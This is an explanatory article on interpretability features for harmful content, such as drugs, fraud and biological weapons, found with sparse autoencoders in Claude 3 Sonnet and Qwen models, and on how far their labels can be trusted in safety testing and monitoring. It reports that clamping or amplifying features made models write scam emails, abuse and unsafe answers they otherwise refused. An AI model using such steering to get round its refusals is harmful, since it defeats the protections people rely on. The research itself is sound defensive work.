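# Internal features for dangerous content and their use in AI safety testing

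## What is an internal feature for harmful content?

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "feature" for a pattern in a model's internal computation that responds to a recognisable subject. The paper, from a team at Anthropic, catalogues features in the company's large language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them, numbered 1M/954062, responds to mentions of harm and abuse, and its description lists drug-related harm, credit card theft and the sexual exploitation of minors.

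These features interest AI safety testers because testers can read them while the model is processing a request, before it produces any answer. Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the fact that these features exist, since a model can represent the concept of lying when it isn't lying.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for the token, called activations. In models like Claude, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so the total halfway through the stack combines the results of all the earlier layers.

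A single number in the list rarely means anything on its own. Anthropic explains in its plain-language account of the study that each concept is spread across many neurons (the network's individual units) and that each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions. If the list held only two numbers, it would mark a point on a sheet of paper, and a direction would be an arrow drawn from the origin. A real model has thousands of axes, but the same geometry applies. A feature is one such direction, and the distance the activations reach along it measures how strongly the property is present.

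*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes activations as a sum of features. If one feature is present at strength x₁ and another at strength x₂, the activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the two features' arrows. The paper gives a familiar example from word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives the vector for "queen". Only the step from features to activations has to be a simple sum, so the strengths can depend on the input in complicated ways. A drug feature can therefore depend on more than keyword counts, because earlier layers may do a lot of processing before they set its strength.

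*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the most recent formal statement, writes the activations for an input x as f(x) = A z(x). The columns of the matrix A are the feature vectors, which together form a dictionary, and z(x) lists their strengths, at most K of which are nonzero for any one input. A second analyst might describe the same activations with a quite different set of features, but the paper's main theorem limits this possibility. If the inputs cover every combination of features, a rival dictionary that makes an efficient trade between its size and the length of its descriptions is either the same dictionary or needs, for some input, at least twice as many features. The theorem assumes an exact description, but the dictionaries that researchers extract from large models are approximate.

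A direction also belongs to one layer of one model. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compared several model families and found that the direction for self-harm is not stable from early to late layers. Further training also changes directions; *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that the direction for harmful requests turned by up to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors. The number 1M/954062 therefore refers to a feature in one particular dictionary for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and can't be used to look up a feature in another model.

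### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have numbers to represent them. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. They call this superposition, and they call the resulting cross-talk between features interference.

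Sparsity matters because features that share a space can interfere with each other when they are active together. In one example, five features are represented by arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the other two read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero (a ReLU) leaves only the active feature, at 0.69. But this fails when two features that are not neighbours are active at strength 1. Each reads only 0.19, which becomes zero, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62 and ends up at 0.31. The arrangement works as long as such features seldom occur together, and most subjects are missing from most passages of text.

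A space with more dimensions has room for more vectors that are almost perpendicular. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the popular claim that 100 dimensions can hold 100,000 vectors at angles between 88 and 92 degrees. That number is too high. By a standard inequality called the Welch bound, any 100,000 vectors in 100 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of at least about 0.1, equivalent to an angle of roughly 84 degrees. The general point still holds, because in 10,000 dimensions the same bound drops to about 0.01. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a stronger version, that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even if the next layer can only read them out linearly.

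Real language models have to represent more features than they have dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that they represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, not counting abstract concepts. Even with superposition, they may not have space for every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that narrow trained networks give some features vectors of almost zero length, even when all features are equally common and important, while wide networks give every feature a vector of appreciable length.

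Features can also overlap because their meanings are related, not just by accident of packing. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models place related features at meaningful angles to one another and share information through this alignment. If so, the features for phishing and scam emails should point partly in the same direction, and a higher reading on one could be caused by the other.

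### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition means that nobody can find the features by reading the activations number by number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set, often called a dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for each feature i from the activations x:

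fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights, the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding them up, and bᵢ is a learned offset. The ReLU sets negative results to zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the feature vectors dᵢ and a learned constant c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these weights to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over many tokens:

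L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the second term, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

Suppose a toy SAE has two-dimensional activations and two features, one for illegal drugs with vector (1, 0) and one for fraud with vector (0, 1). The encoder weights equal these vectors, both offsets are −0.5, the constant c is zero and λ is 1. For the activations x = (4.5, 0.5), the encoder gives the drug feature 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 and the fraud feature 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The decoder rebuilds (4, 0). The error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and the penalty is 4, so the loss is 4.5. If the SAE also set the fraud feature to 0.5, the error would fall by 0.25 but the penalty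 would rise by 0.5, raising the loss to 4.75. The penalty therefore favors leaving the weak fraud feature at zero, which is how it produces sparsity.

The same penalty makes feature values too low. The drug feature, for example, gets a value of 4 although the activations reach 4.5 in that direction. Templeton and colleagues list this "shrinkage" among the weaknesses of their method.

An SAE is trained on activations without labels. After training, a person or another model examines the inputs on which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "illegal drugs".

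### The Claude 3 Sonnet study and its harm features

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected to find abstract features there, and the residual stream is smaller than the other obvious place to look, so working with it takes less compute. The SAEs have 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features, and the prefixes 1M, 4M and 34M in feature identifiers show which SAE a feature comes from. On average, fewer than 300 features are active on a token. The reconstructed activations explain at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the SAEs miss up to about a third of it.

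About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million working features. The share of dead features was 35% in the 4M dictionary and 2% in the smallest.

Anthropic has not published the width of Sonnet's residual stream. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, has a residual stream of about 12,000 dimensions. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that if Sonnet's were equally wide, the smallest dictionary would have 83 features per dimension and the largest over 2,800. The post's author is confident only that the ratio for the smallest dictionary exceeds 30.

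Templeton and colleagues tested whether the SAE's features could be read directly from single neurons by comparing a sample of features from the 1M dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so they concluded that the features are not simply individual neurons. The forum post objects that 0.3 is far above chance, since correlations in a simulation with random data did not reach 0.02. Both observations can be true, because features can draw on particular neurons more than chance would predict while most still have no single neuron that matches them closely. The features were also easier to interpret on average in an automated comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, in which another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote explanations and then predicted activations it had not yet seen.

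The SAEs were trained on text similar to the model's own training data, not on images or on conversations in user-assistant format. Many features still respond to pictures of their subject and to mentions of it in several languages.

An appendix to the study lists features that might matter for safety. Those for the harms most relevant here are below, with slightly shortened descriptions.

| Subject | Identifier | Description |
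|---|---|---|
| Several harms together | 1M/954062 | Harm and abuse, including drug-related harm, credit card theft and sexual exploitation of minors |
| Making drugs | 34M/33413594 | How to make drugs, often illegal ones |
| Making drugs | 1M/271068 | Making weapons or drugs |
| Phishing | 1M/947328 | Phishing or spoofing attacks |
| Scam emails | 34M/15460472 | Contents of scam or spam emails |
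| Biological weapons | 34M/25499719 | The threat of biological weapons |
| Biological weapons | 1M/814830 | Biological weapons and warfare |
| Biological weapons | 34M/18446190 | Biological weapons and viruses |

The appendix's headings and feature descriptions need careful reading. Feature 1M/954062 is listed under "Power-seeking behavior", beside features for political revolution and plots to take over the world, although the appendix also has a heading for dangerous or criminal behaviour. The main text introduces 34M/25499719 as a feature related to the production of biological weapons, but the appendix describes it as discussion of the threat they pose. The difference matters a lot to a safety tester, because the appendix's description would also fit a newspaper article on arms control. A Claude model wrote most of these descriptions, and a one-line label can easily be too broad or too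 narrow for the feature.

### Clamping and attribution

An SAE shows which features are active. To learn whether a feature affects what the model produces, researchers intervene on it.

Clamping holds a feature at a chosen value while the model runs, so researchers can compare the output with the ordinary one. Templeton and colleagues first split the activations into the part the SAE rebuilds and the remainder it misses. They change the one feature in the rebuilt part, add the remainder back unchanged, and run the later layers on the result. They do this at every token. In the toy case above, the rebuilt part is (4, 0) and the remainder is (0.5, 0.5). Clamping the drug feature to zero gives (0.5, 0.5), and clamping it to 20 gives (20.5, 0.5).

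The study expresses clamped values as multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues mostly used values between −10 and 10 times that maximum, and found that interesting effects usually required going outside the natural range. At around 100 times, the output collapsed into repetition. The model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was clamped to ten times its maximum, and it wrote a scam email that it otherwise declined to write when the scam-email feature was clamped to the same multiple. These results show that a direction can influence the output, but they are weaker evidence of what it does at ordinary strength, because the clamp puts the model in a state that no normal input produces.

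Attribution estimates a feature's influence without altering the run. Before a model picks its next word it gives every candidate a score, and the analyst chooses two candidates to compare, for instance a word that begins a refusal and a word that begins an answer. The gradient of the difference between the two scores records how fast that difference would change if each activation moved slightly. The attribution is then

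activation of the feature × (feature vector · gradient)

Suppose the drug feature has activation 4 and the dot product of its vector with the gradient is 0.3. Its contribution is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 in favour of the first word. Switching the feature off should narrow the gap between the scores by about 1.2. Because these scores are logarithmic, this would divide the odds of the first word against the second by about 3.3. A negative dot product would mean the feature raised the second word's score relative to the first.

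The figure is an estimate because it assumes that the slope measured at one point stays constant, while the network's real response may be nonlinear. Ablation checks the effect directly by setting the feature to zero and running the model again, which requires a separate run for every active feature at every position. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found that the effect of ablation had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution, but only 0.12 with the feature's activation.

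That second number, attribution, matters a good deal for harm features. One of the two prompts asked for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant had played. The feature for his team, the Lakers, was among the five most influential but only the 70th most active. Similarly, a strong reading on a feature for drugs or fraud shows that the subject is present, but not whether the feature affects the next word. Templeton and colleagues used attribution to find the features behind a refusal to explain drug synthesis. The top one was a general harm feature, whose identifier they do not give.

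### Probes

A probe reaches a direction by another route. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property chosen in advance, and it needs examples that somebody has already labelled. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical set: 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts from a public collection. The probe computes a score s = w · a + b from the activations a, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to reduce the loss

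log(1 + exp(−y s))

where y is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a benign one. A score of 2 on a harmful prompt costs about 0.13, and the same score on a benign prompt costs about 2.13, so training pushes the two groups apart. A further penalty drives most of the weights to zero. The researchers then set the threshold for an alarm so that at most 5% of benign prompts in a held-out sample would trigger it.

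The probe in this case took the activations of SAE features as input, so the two tools can be combined. Other probes use the model's raw activations. Probes can have millions of parameters. Those in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million, though this is less than 0.2% of the size of the model they monitor.

The choice between an SAE and a probe depends partly on how much compute each needs. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train but yields millions of features at once, including some that nobody thought to look for. A probe takes little compute, but each new property requires its own labelled examples, and the probe learns whatever separates those examples, so it may detect vocabulary as much as harm.

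In a small comparison, Templeton and colleagues took seven SAE features that had steered the model successfully and built an alternative direction for each by subtracting the average activations on negative examples from the average on positive ones. In two cases the alternative steered the model about equally well. In the other five, including one about drug manufacture, only the SAE feature worked. The test favoured the SAE because the team chose only features already known to work and built each alternative from just one or two examples. They say the simpler method may do as well or better with more data.

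### Red-teaming and safety evaluation

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. A safety evaluation is a planned measurement of how often a model does something harmful, or whether it can, usually with a fixed set of prompts and a rule for grading the answers. Both usually judge the model by its output, so they can miss a harmful ability that training has suppressed on the prompts testers try but that another prompt would bring out.

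Anthropic suggested in 2024 that features could serve as a "test set for safety", used to look for problems that remain after ordinary training has removed every visible one. For this to work, the features must keep their meaning on inputs unlike those on which researchers found them. Templeton and colleagues found it encouraging that features learned from text alone respond to images, and that a feature for security flaws in software responds to both general discussion of such flaws and faulty code. They call these observations very preliminary and state that their study does not show any feature to be useful for safety in practice.

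## How are such features found, and how far can their labels be trusted?

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contain almost 39 million features in total, too many for anyone to read through. Templeton and colleagues therefore started from a subject, such as fraud, and searched for features that respond to it. Labels speed up the search because a researcher can scan a list of active features by name. They also influence what a tester believes a feature detects, so an error in a label carries over into any test that uses the feature.

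### Four ways to search a dictionary

The simplest way to find a feature is to run a sentence about the subject through the model, pick a word in it and list the features that activate most strongly on that word. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature in the 34M dictionary was the one for that bridge. The next four responded, respectively, to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Even a well-chosen prompt returns features for the subject, its wording and its wider category, and the researcher has to choose among them.

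Researchers can also look for features of a behaviour with a single prompt. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues searched Alibaba's open Qwen3 models for refusal features using one harmful request about computer hacking and one refusal. They kept only the activations from the reply's tokens and ranked features by how often and how strongly each was active. With so little text, a feature for apologies or for hacking could rank as high as one for refusal.

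The top features on a single prompt often concern its punctuation or syntax, so Templeton and colleagues used several prompts on the same subject and kept the features active on all of them. They often added negative prompts and discarded any feature that was active on those too. In a search for features about making drugs, cooking recipes would be useful negatives because they share the step-by-step form. The result depends heavily on the choice of negatives. If they are all harmless, the search can't separate a feature for drugs from a feature for harm in general.

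Negative examples mattered most with images, since some features respond strongly to almost any picture. After the team removed features that were also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the bridge feature ranked first for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. For security flaws in software, the team also trained a linear classifier on feature activity to see which features separated secure from vulnerable code, using a small set of examples of both.

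A third method starts from one relevant feature and needs no prompt. It ranks other features by their cosine similarity to that feature, which is the dot product of the two feature vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The team found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and features for Yosemite and tourist regions in other countries further away. A tester who has a phishing feature could search its neighbours for other kinds of fraud, though a neighbour may represent a related but harmless subject.

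The last method ranks features by attribution, which is how Templeton and colleagues found the general harm feature behind the refusal to explain drug synthesis. They describe it as active on texts about drugs, credit card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The label of 1M/954062 also combines drugs with credit card theft, which is unusual, so the two are probably the same feature. However, the paper doesn't confirm this, and the label leaves out slurs and adds the sexual exploitation of minors. Attribution measures only a feature's effect on one choice between words on one prompt, so it can miss features that respond to the subject without affecting that choice.

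### Safe-SAIL's paired queries

Searching with a handful of prompts finds some features on a subject but doesn't show how many it missed. In *Safe-SAIL* (2025, revised 2026), Weng, Zheng and colleagues tried to search more systematically. They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, using 10,000 pairs of queries about politics, pornography, violence and terror. One query in each pair contains a sensitive concept, and the other is a language model's rewrite that removes the concept and changes as little else as possible.

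Their SAEs use a rule called TopK, which keeps the k strongest features at each token and sets the others to zero. Each SAE has 20,480 features, ten for every dimension of its input. For each feature the researchers compute

freq = (1/n) Σᵢ Cᵢ (1 − Dᵢ)

where n is the number of pairs, Cᵢ is 1 if the feature is active on the original query in pair i, and Dᵢ is 1 if it is active on the rewritten one. Both are otherwise 0. A pair therefore counts only if the feature is active on the original and silent on the rewrite.

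For example, suppose a feature is active on six of the originals in ten pairs about violence. It is also active on the rewrite in two of those six pairs, and on the rewrite alone in one other pair. Only the four pairs where it is active on the original but not the rewrite count, so freq = 4/10 = 0.4. Weng and colleagues count the features with a freq above 0.25 to predict how many useful safety features an SAE will yield, before they spend compute on labelling them.

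To choose which features to label, they use two other measures:

precision = ΣC / (ΣC + ΣD)

recall = ΣC / n

The example has a precision of 6/(6 + 3), or 0.67, and a recall of 0.6. It fails the filter, which requires a precision above 0.75 and a recall above 0.2. This stricter filter is needed because a feature active at random on half of all queries would have a freq of 0.25. The recall threshold is low because a good feature may cover only a small part of a domain, such as one type of violent crime.

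The released collection has 1,758 labelled features from five layers of the model, and 309 of them concern pornography. The four domains do not include drugs or fraud. Of the three harms in the label of 1M/954062, only the sexual exploitation of minors appears, in a case study of a query about child abuse. When the query was in English, features for individual words became active in the early layers, followed by features for sexual exploitation, and the model refused. The exploitation features were weak or inactive for a Hindi query, and the model did not refuse. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the concept in Hindi, but the model may instead represent the concept along directions that their SAEs did not learn.

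The pairs limit what a feature's score can show. In one pair from the politics set, the rewrite changes little except the name of a Christian church, which the dataset classes as a cult, to "Baptist". The rest of the query is a harmless request about computer code. A feature for the church's name would pass that pair as easily as a feature for cults. In a pair about insults, the rewrite removes the swearing along with the insult, so the pair doesn't distinguish a feature for profanity from one for hostility.

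### Why the number of features depends on sparsity

Weng and colleagues compared SAEs with different values of k on the output of layer 17's MLP, a block of neurons. A higher k lets more features be active at once, so sparsity is lower.

| k | Reconstruction error | Features with freq above 0.25 | Safety features | Average explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 | 0.37 |
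| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 | none |

The SAE that rebuilt the activations most accurately yielded no safety features. Since all five SAEs read the same activations, this result can't mean that the model has no concept of violence or pornography. The number of safety features also depends on where the SAE reads the model. At k = 200, an SAE on the residual stream of the same layer yielded 505, fewer than half as many as the one on the MLP output.

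The researchers' explanation is that sensitive subjects are rare and take up a small part of the space. At k = 20, the few available features cluster around common directions. As k rises, more features become available for narrower subjects. By k = 500, the feature vectors are closest to perpendicular and spread across the whole space, which leaves fewer for rare subjects. At higher values, the vectors overlap again and each feature contributes to many unrelated subjects. In a toy simulation with 40 features in 20 dimensions, where safety examples carried a tenth of the normal weight, the number of features that separated safety examples from the rest similarly peaked at a lower k than the one with the least overlap.

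Chance may account for part of the fall. Suppose a feature counts as active on a query if any token activates it, and all 20,480 features are equally common. On a 30-token query, a given feature would then be active about 3% of the time at k = 20, 25% at k = 200 and 95% at k = 2,000. At k = 2,000, a feature would usually be active on both queries in a pair, so its precision would be close to 0.5 and it could not pass the filter. Real features are not equally common, and a stricter definition of "active" would change these numbers, but the zero at k = 2,000 may still result as much from the filter as from the SAE.

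### What explanation scores measure

Weng and colleagues have a reasoning model write each label from examples at several levels of activation. To score a label, they give a model the label and a text and ask it to predict where the feature will be active. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the label gives no useful information.

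The averages in the table are modest. A label that scores 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variance in the feature's activations, since this share is the square of the correlation. The researchers regard labels above 0.2 as interpretable by people, but a label just above that threshold accounts for only about 4%. The score also depends on which model writes the label, so a low score can come from a poor description of a coherent feature. Labels by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33 on average, against 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for QwQ-32B.

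Predicting a feature's activation on every token takes a lot of compute, so the researchers divided each text into eight segments and asked only whether each segment would activate the feature. This cut the amount of generated text by about 55%, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the token-by-token scores. They also had a language model rate, from 0 to 10, how many unrelated ideas each label mixes together. The average at k = 200 was 1.7, but the rating model was given only the label, so a label that describes a single idea would score low even if the feature responds to several unrelated ones.

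Testing features on contrasting inputs can reveal more than their scores. Three features had scores above 0.4 and labels about adult websites. Weng and colleagues asked the model about 20 real adult sites, 20 invented ones with similar addresses and 20 ordinary sites. The feature from layer 26 was active on the real adult sites but almost inactive on the ordinary sites and most of the invented ones. The two from layer 17 tracked the form of the address, which was similar for the real and invented adult sites. All three were nearly inactive on one well-known subscription site, even though the model consistently classed it as adult. A tester who relied on the labels would have missed both this gap and the difference between the features.

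Changing a feature's value is another way to check its label. In a preliminary trial, the model gave unsafe answers to 22% of queries with a pornography feature switched off and 74% with the feature strongly amplified. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from about 50% to 28%, close to the 25% that guessing would earn on its four-option questions. The feature affects the output in the expected direction, but amplifying it that strongly also damages the model's other abilities. Amplifying a profanity feature raised the share of unsafe answers to abusive queries in English from 0% with the feature switched off to 98% at the highest strength. The researchers report such trials for only these two of their 1,758 features.

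### Split and missing features

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, a process called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the 1M dictionary, two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. Their list of safety features suggests that features for harmful content split too. Feature 1M/271068 covers making weapons or drugs, while the 34M dictionary has separate features for making drugs, for the chemicals used in illegal manufacture, and for improvised weapons. At least four of the listed features in the 34M dictionary concern biological weapons.

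Splitting can leave gaps in a broad feature. In a study by He and colleagues, an SAE with about 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less consistently than one with 16,000 when applied to the outputs of the attention blocks. They suggest that part of the cause may be feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a broader feature's activation. In a safety test, a fraud feature might then fail to activate on a phishing email because a separate phishing feature activates instead. A tester who watched only the fraud feature would conclude that the model had not detected the fraud.

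Other features are missing altogether. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how often it appears in text. A concept is more likely than not to have one if its frequency is above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of working features. The largest dictionary has 12 million working features, so the threshold is roughly one mention per 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working features to have an even chance.

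An obscure drug or a new type of fraud may therefore have no feature of its own, even if the model knows a lot about it. The information can still be present in a combination of features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, so a tester can't infer from a missing feature that the model lacks the knowledge. One remedy is to train the SAE on text about the subject being tested. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that an SAE trained only on chess data produced only chess features. Weng and colleagues similarly trained their SAEs on queries and responses from their four domains.

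### One feature for several harms

The label of feature 1M/954062 combines drug-related harm, credit card theft and the sexual exploitation of minors, and there are at least three possible explanations. The feature may represent harm in general. It may respond to lists of prohibited things, such as website rules and content policies, where these subjects often appear together. Or the dictionary may have been too small to have separate features for rare subjects, so one feature covers all three.

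Templeton and colleagues' work on a feature for errors in code shows how to choose between such readings. They first saw the feature respond to a misspelled variable name in Python. It also responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to a misspelling in ordinary English, which ruled out a general typo detector, but it did respond to division by zero, so it was not limited to misspellings. They described it as a feature for a broad variety of errors in code only after these checks.

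They published no such series for 1M/954062. A suitable one would use texts on which the three readings make different predictions:

| Text | General notion of harm | Lists of prohibited things | Small dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story about one harm in the label | Active | Weak or silent | Active |
| News story about a harm not in the label, such as arson | Active | Weak or silent | Mostly silent |
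| Website rules that ban several of the harms | Active | Active | Active |
| Park rules that ban dogs and glass bottles | Silent | Active | Silent |

News reports and legal texts would be enough for the passages on child exploitation. The park rules test whether the feature responds to prohibition itself. If the rules did not activate the feature, it might still respond to lists of serious harms, so the news stories are the more important comparison.

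Comparing dictionaries would add a second kind of evidence. If the small dictionary merged three subjects, the larger ones should contain a separate feature for each, with a vector fairly close to that of 1M/954062. Suppose the merged vector is the average of three narrow vectors of length 1, and each pair of narrow vectors has cosine similarity c. The merged vector's similarity to each narrow one is then √((1 + 2c)/3), which is 0.58 if the subjects have nothing in common (c = 0) and 0.82 if they share a large component (c = 0.5). A similarity near 0.58 would suggest that the subjects were merged only because the dictionary was small. A higher one would suggest that they were merged because the model already represents them as related. The general-harm and small-dictionary readings would then both be partly right.

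The evidence so far leans towards a general notion of harm rather than a detector of lists. If 1M/954062 is the feature that attribution found behind the drug refusal, it was active on a single question about one drug, where a detector of lists should have been inactive. The larger 34M dictionary also has a broad feature, 34M/6799349, whose label covers violence, illegality, discrimination, sexual content and other offensive or unethical concepts. But that label also resembles the headings of a content policy, so it does little to rule out a feature for lists of prohibited things.

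### Labels and weak activations

Researchers usually label a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, so the label may poorly describe texts that activate it weakly. Templeton and colleagues measured this for four features with simple meanings, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They took about 1,000 activations of each and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the label matched the text, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Texts with strong activations matched the labels closely, but the match worsened as activation fell. The bridge feature responded weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which holes to use for mechanical parts.

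This pattern could have several causes. A feature's activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that a subject is present, or how central an example is to that subject. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, other features may interfere, or the label may be slightly wrong. The cause matters for a harm feature, because a weak activation would still be a useful warning if it reflected low confidence, but would be noise if it came from interference.

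In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (June 2024), Robert Aizi argues that such labels give a false sense of security. He estimates by eye from the published chart that the bridge label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, and by the study's own ratings the text is typically irrelevant to the bridge. The random examples shown with each feature can hide this. Templeton and colleagues drew them from evenly spaced bands of activation strength, so strong activations are far more common among the examples than in ordinary text.

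Aizi's practical concern is monitoring. An alarm that went off whenever a code-error feature was active would produce many false positives, and one with a higher threshold would miss some real errors. The same would apply to a feature for drugs or fraud. Testers can't set the threshold from the label alone and have to measure the feature's activity on harmful and harmless text.

Templeton and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that very weak activations probably mean little and that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They add that setting weak activations to zero can make a feature more specific without much loss in reconstruction. This is a reasonable defence of a feature's label when the feature is strongly active. It doesn't justify comparing different features by strength, since a feature's activation is a poor guide to its effect on the output. A commenter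 on Aizi's post accepts that small activations matter less, but points out that later layers may still use them in computations that nobody has interpreted.

The same label can look good or bad depending on the metric. One test in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, uses pairs of prompts and measures accuracy both as a plain average and as an average weighted by activation. Suppose a label leads to the right answer on both pairs with activation 1 and on four of the eight pairs with activation 0.05. The plain accuracy is 6/10, or 60%, and the weighted accuracy is 2.2/2.4, or 92%. The weighted figure is more relevant to a tester who will act only on strong activations, and the plain figure to one who will use every activation.

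All these tests start from texts on which the feature is active, so they measure specificity, which is how often the subject is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the subject is present. Templeton and colleagues say they found this harder to measure, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. As a basic check, they ran the model on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation each time. A safety tester needs a similar check for each harm, because a feature with an accurate label may still be inactive on most of the harmful requests about its subject.

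### Do the same features recur in a larger dictionary?

If features reflect how the model represents the world, a subject with a feature in one dictionary should usually have a related feature in a larger one. Aizi checked this with the appendix of safety features, which lists 22 features from the 1M dictionary. For 7 of them, he found a related label among the listed features from the 34M dictionary. He found none for 1M/954062 or for the phishing feature, 1M/947328. He concludes that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features, and that whether they find an important one may depend on the random starting point of training.

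A commenter replied that the list was never meant to be exhaustive, and estimated an 80% chance that a search of the full dictionary would find counterparts for at least some of the missing features. This objection is strong, because the appendix names fewer than 70 of the about 12 million working features in the 34M dictionary. Aizi conceded that the list might be incomplete but asked how the team had chosen it, since some pairs matched too neatly for random checking. Much of the answer is that the team searched mainly with targeted prompts, so a feature could reach the list only if somebody had searched for its subject in that dictionary.

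The count also depends on how loosely one matches labels. Aizi paired "Villainous plots to take over the world" with "Expressions of desire to seize power", which are related but not the same. By that standard, the phishing feature he left unmatched could reasonably be paired with the scam-email feature, 34M/15460472, which is not in his table. These two labels also differ, since the first covers descriptions of phishing attacks and the second covers the contents of scam emails. Adding the pair would raise the count to 8 of 22.

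Aizi matched 34M/6799349 with 1M/106594, a feature for various kinds of criminal behaviour, and used each feature from the 34M dictionary only once. The broad label of 34M/6799349 would suit 1M/954062 at least as well. If one 34M feature could be matched with two 1M features, the count would rise from 7 to 9 of 22 (41%), still a minority. All nine matches rest on labels alone.

Comparing vectors and activations would give a firmer answer than comparing labels. The 1M and 34M dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so researchers with access to both could compute the cosine similarity between 1M/954062 and every feature in the larger one, then check whether the closest matches activate on the same texts. The appendix gives no such figures. To test Aizi's point about random starting points, researchers would also need to train two dictionaries of equal size, because the 1M and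 34M dictionaries differ in size as well as training run.

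## Does a feature for a harmful topic make the model produce harm?

A feature for a harmful subject can push a model towards harmful output or away from it. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to synthesise methamphetamine, a general feature for harm contributed most to the refusal. In other experiments in the study, the model wrote a scam email and racist abuse after the team forced a feature far above its usual strength. A tester who knows only that a feature exists can't tell which effect to expect.

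### The feature behind "cannot"

The team took the question about methamphetamine, began the reply with "I" and used attribution to rank the active features by their contribution to the next word, "cannot". The general harm feature ranked first, so in this run, at least, it pushed the model towards refusing.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Attribution compares two possible next words, and Templeton and colleagues don't name the alternative to "cannot" for this prompt. If it was a word that begins an answer, the feature pushed the model towards refusing, but if it was a word such as "apologize", the feature only pushed the model towards one form of refusal over another. The choice of alternative can affect which features attribution finds. On their basketball prompt, some alternatives brought up features with no obvious connection to the answer. They also don't report the size of the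 attribution or any run with the feature switched off.

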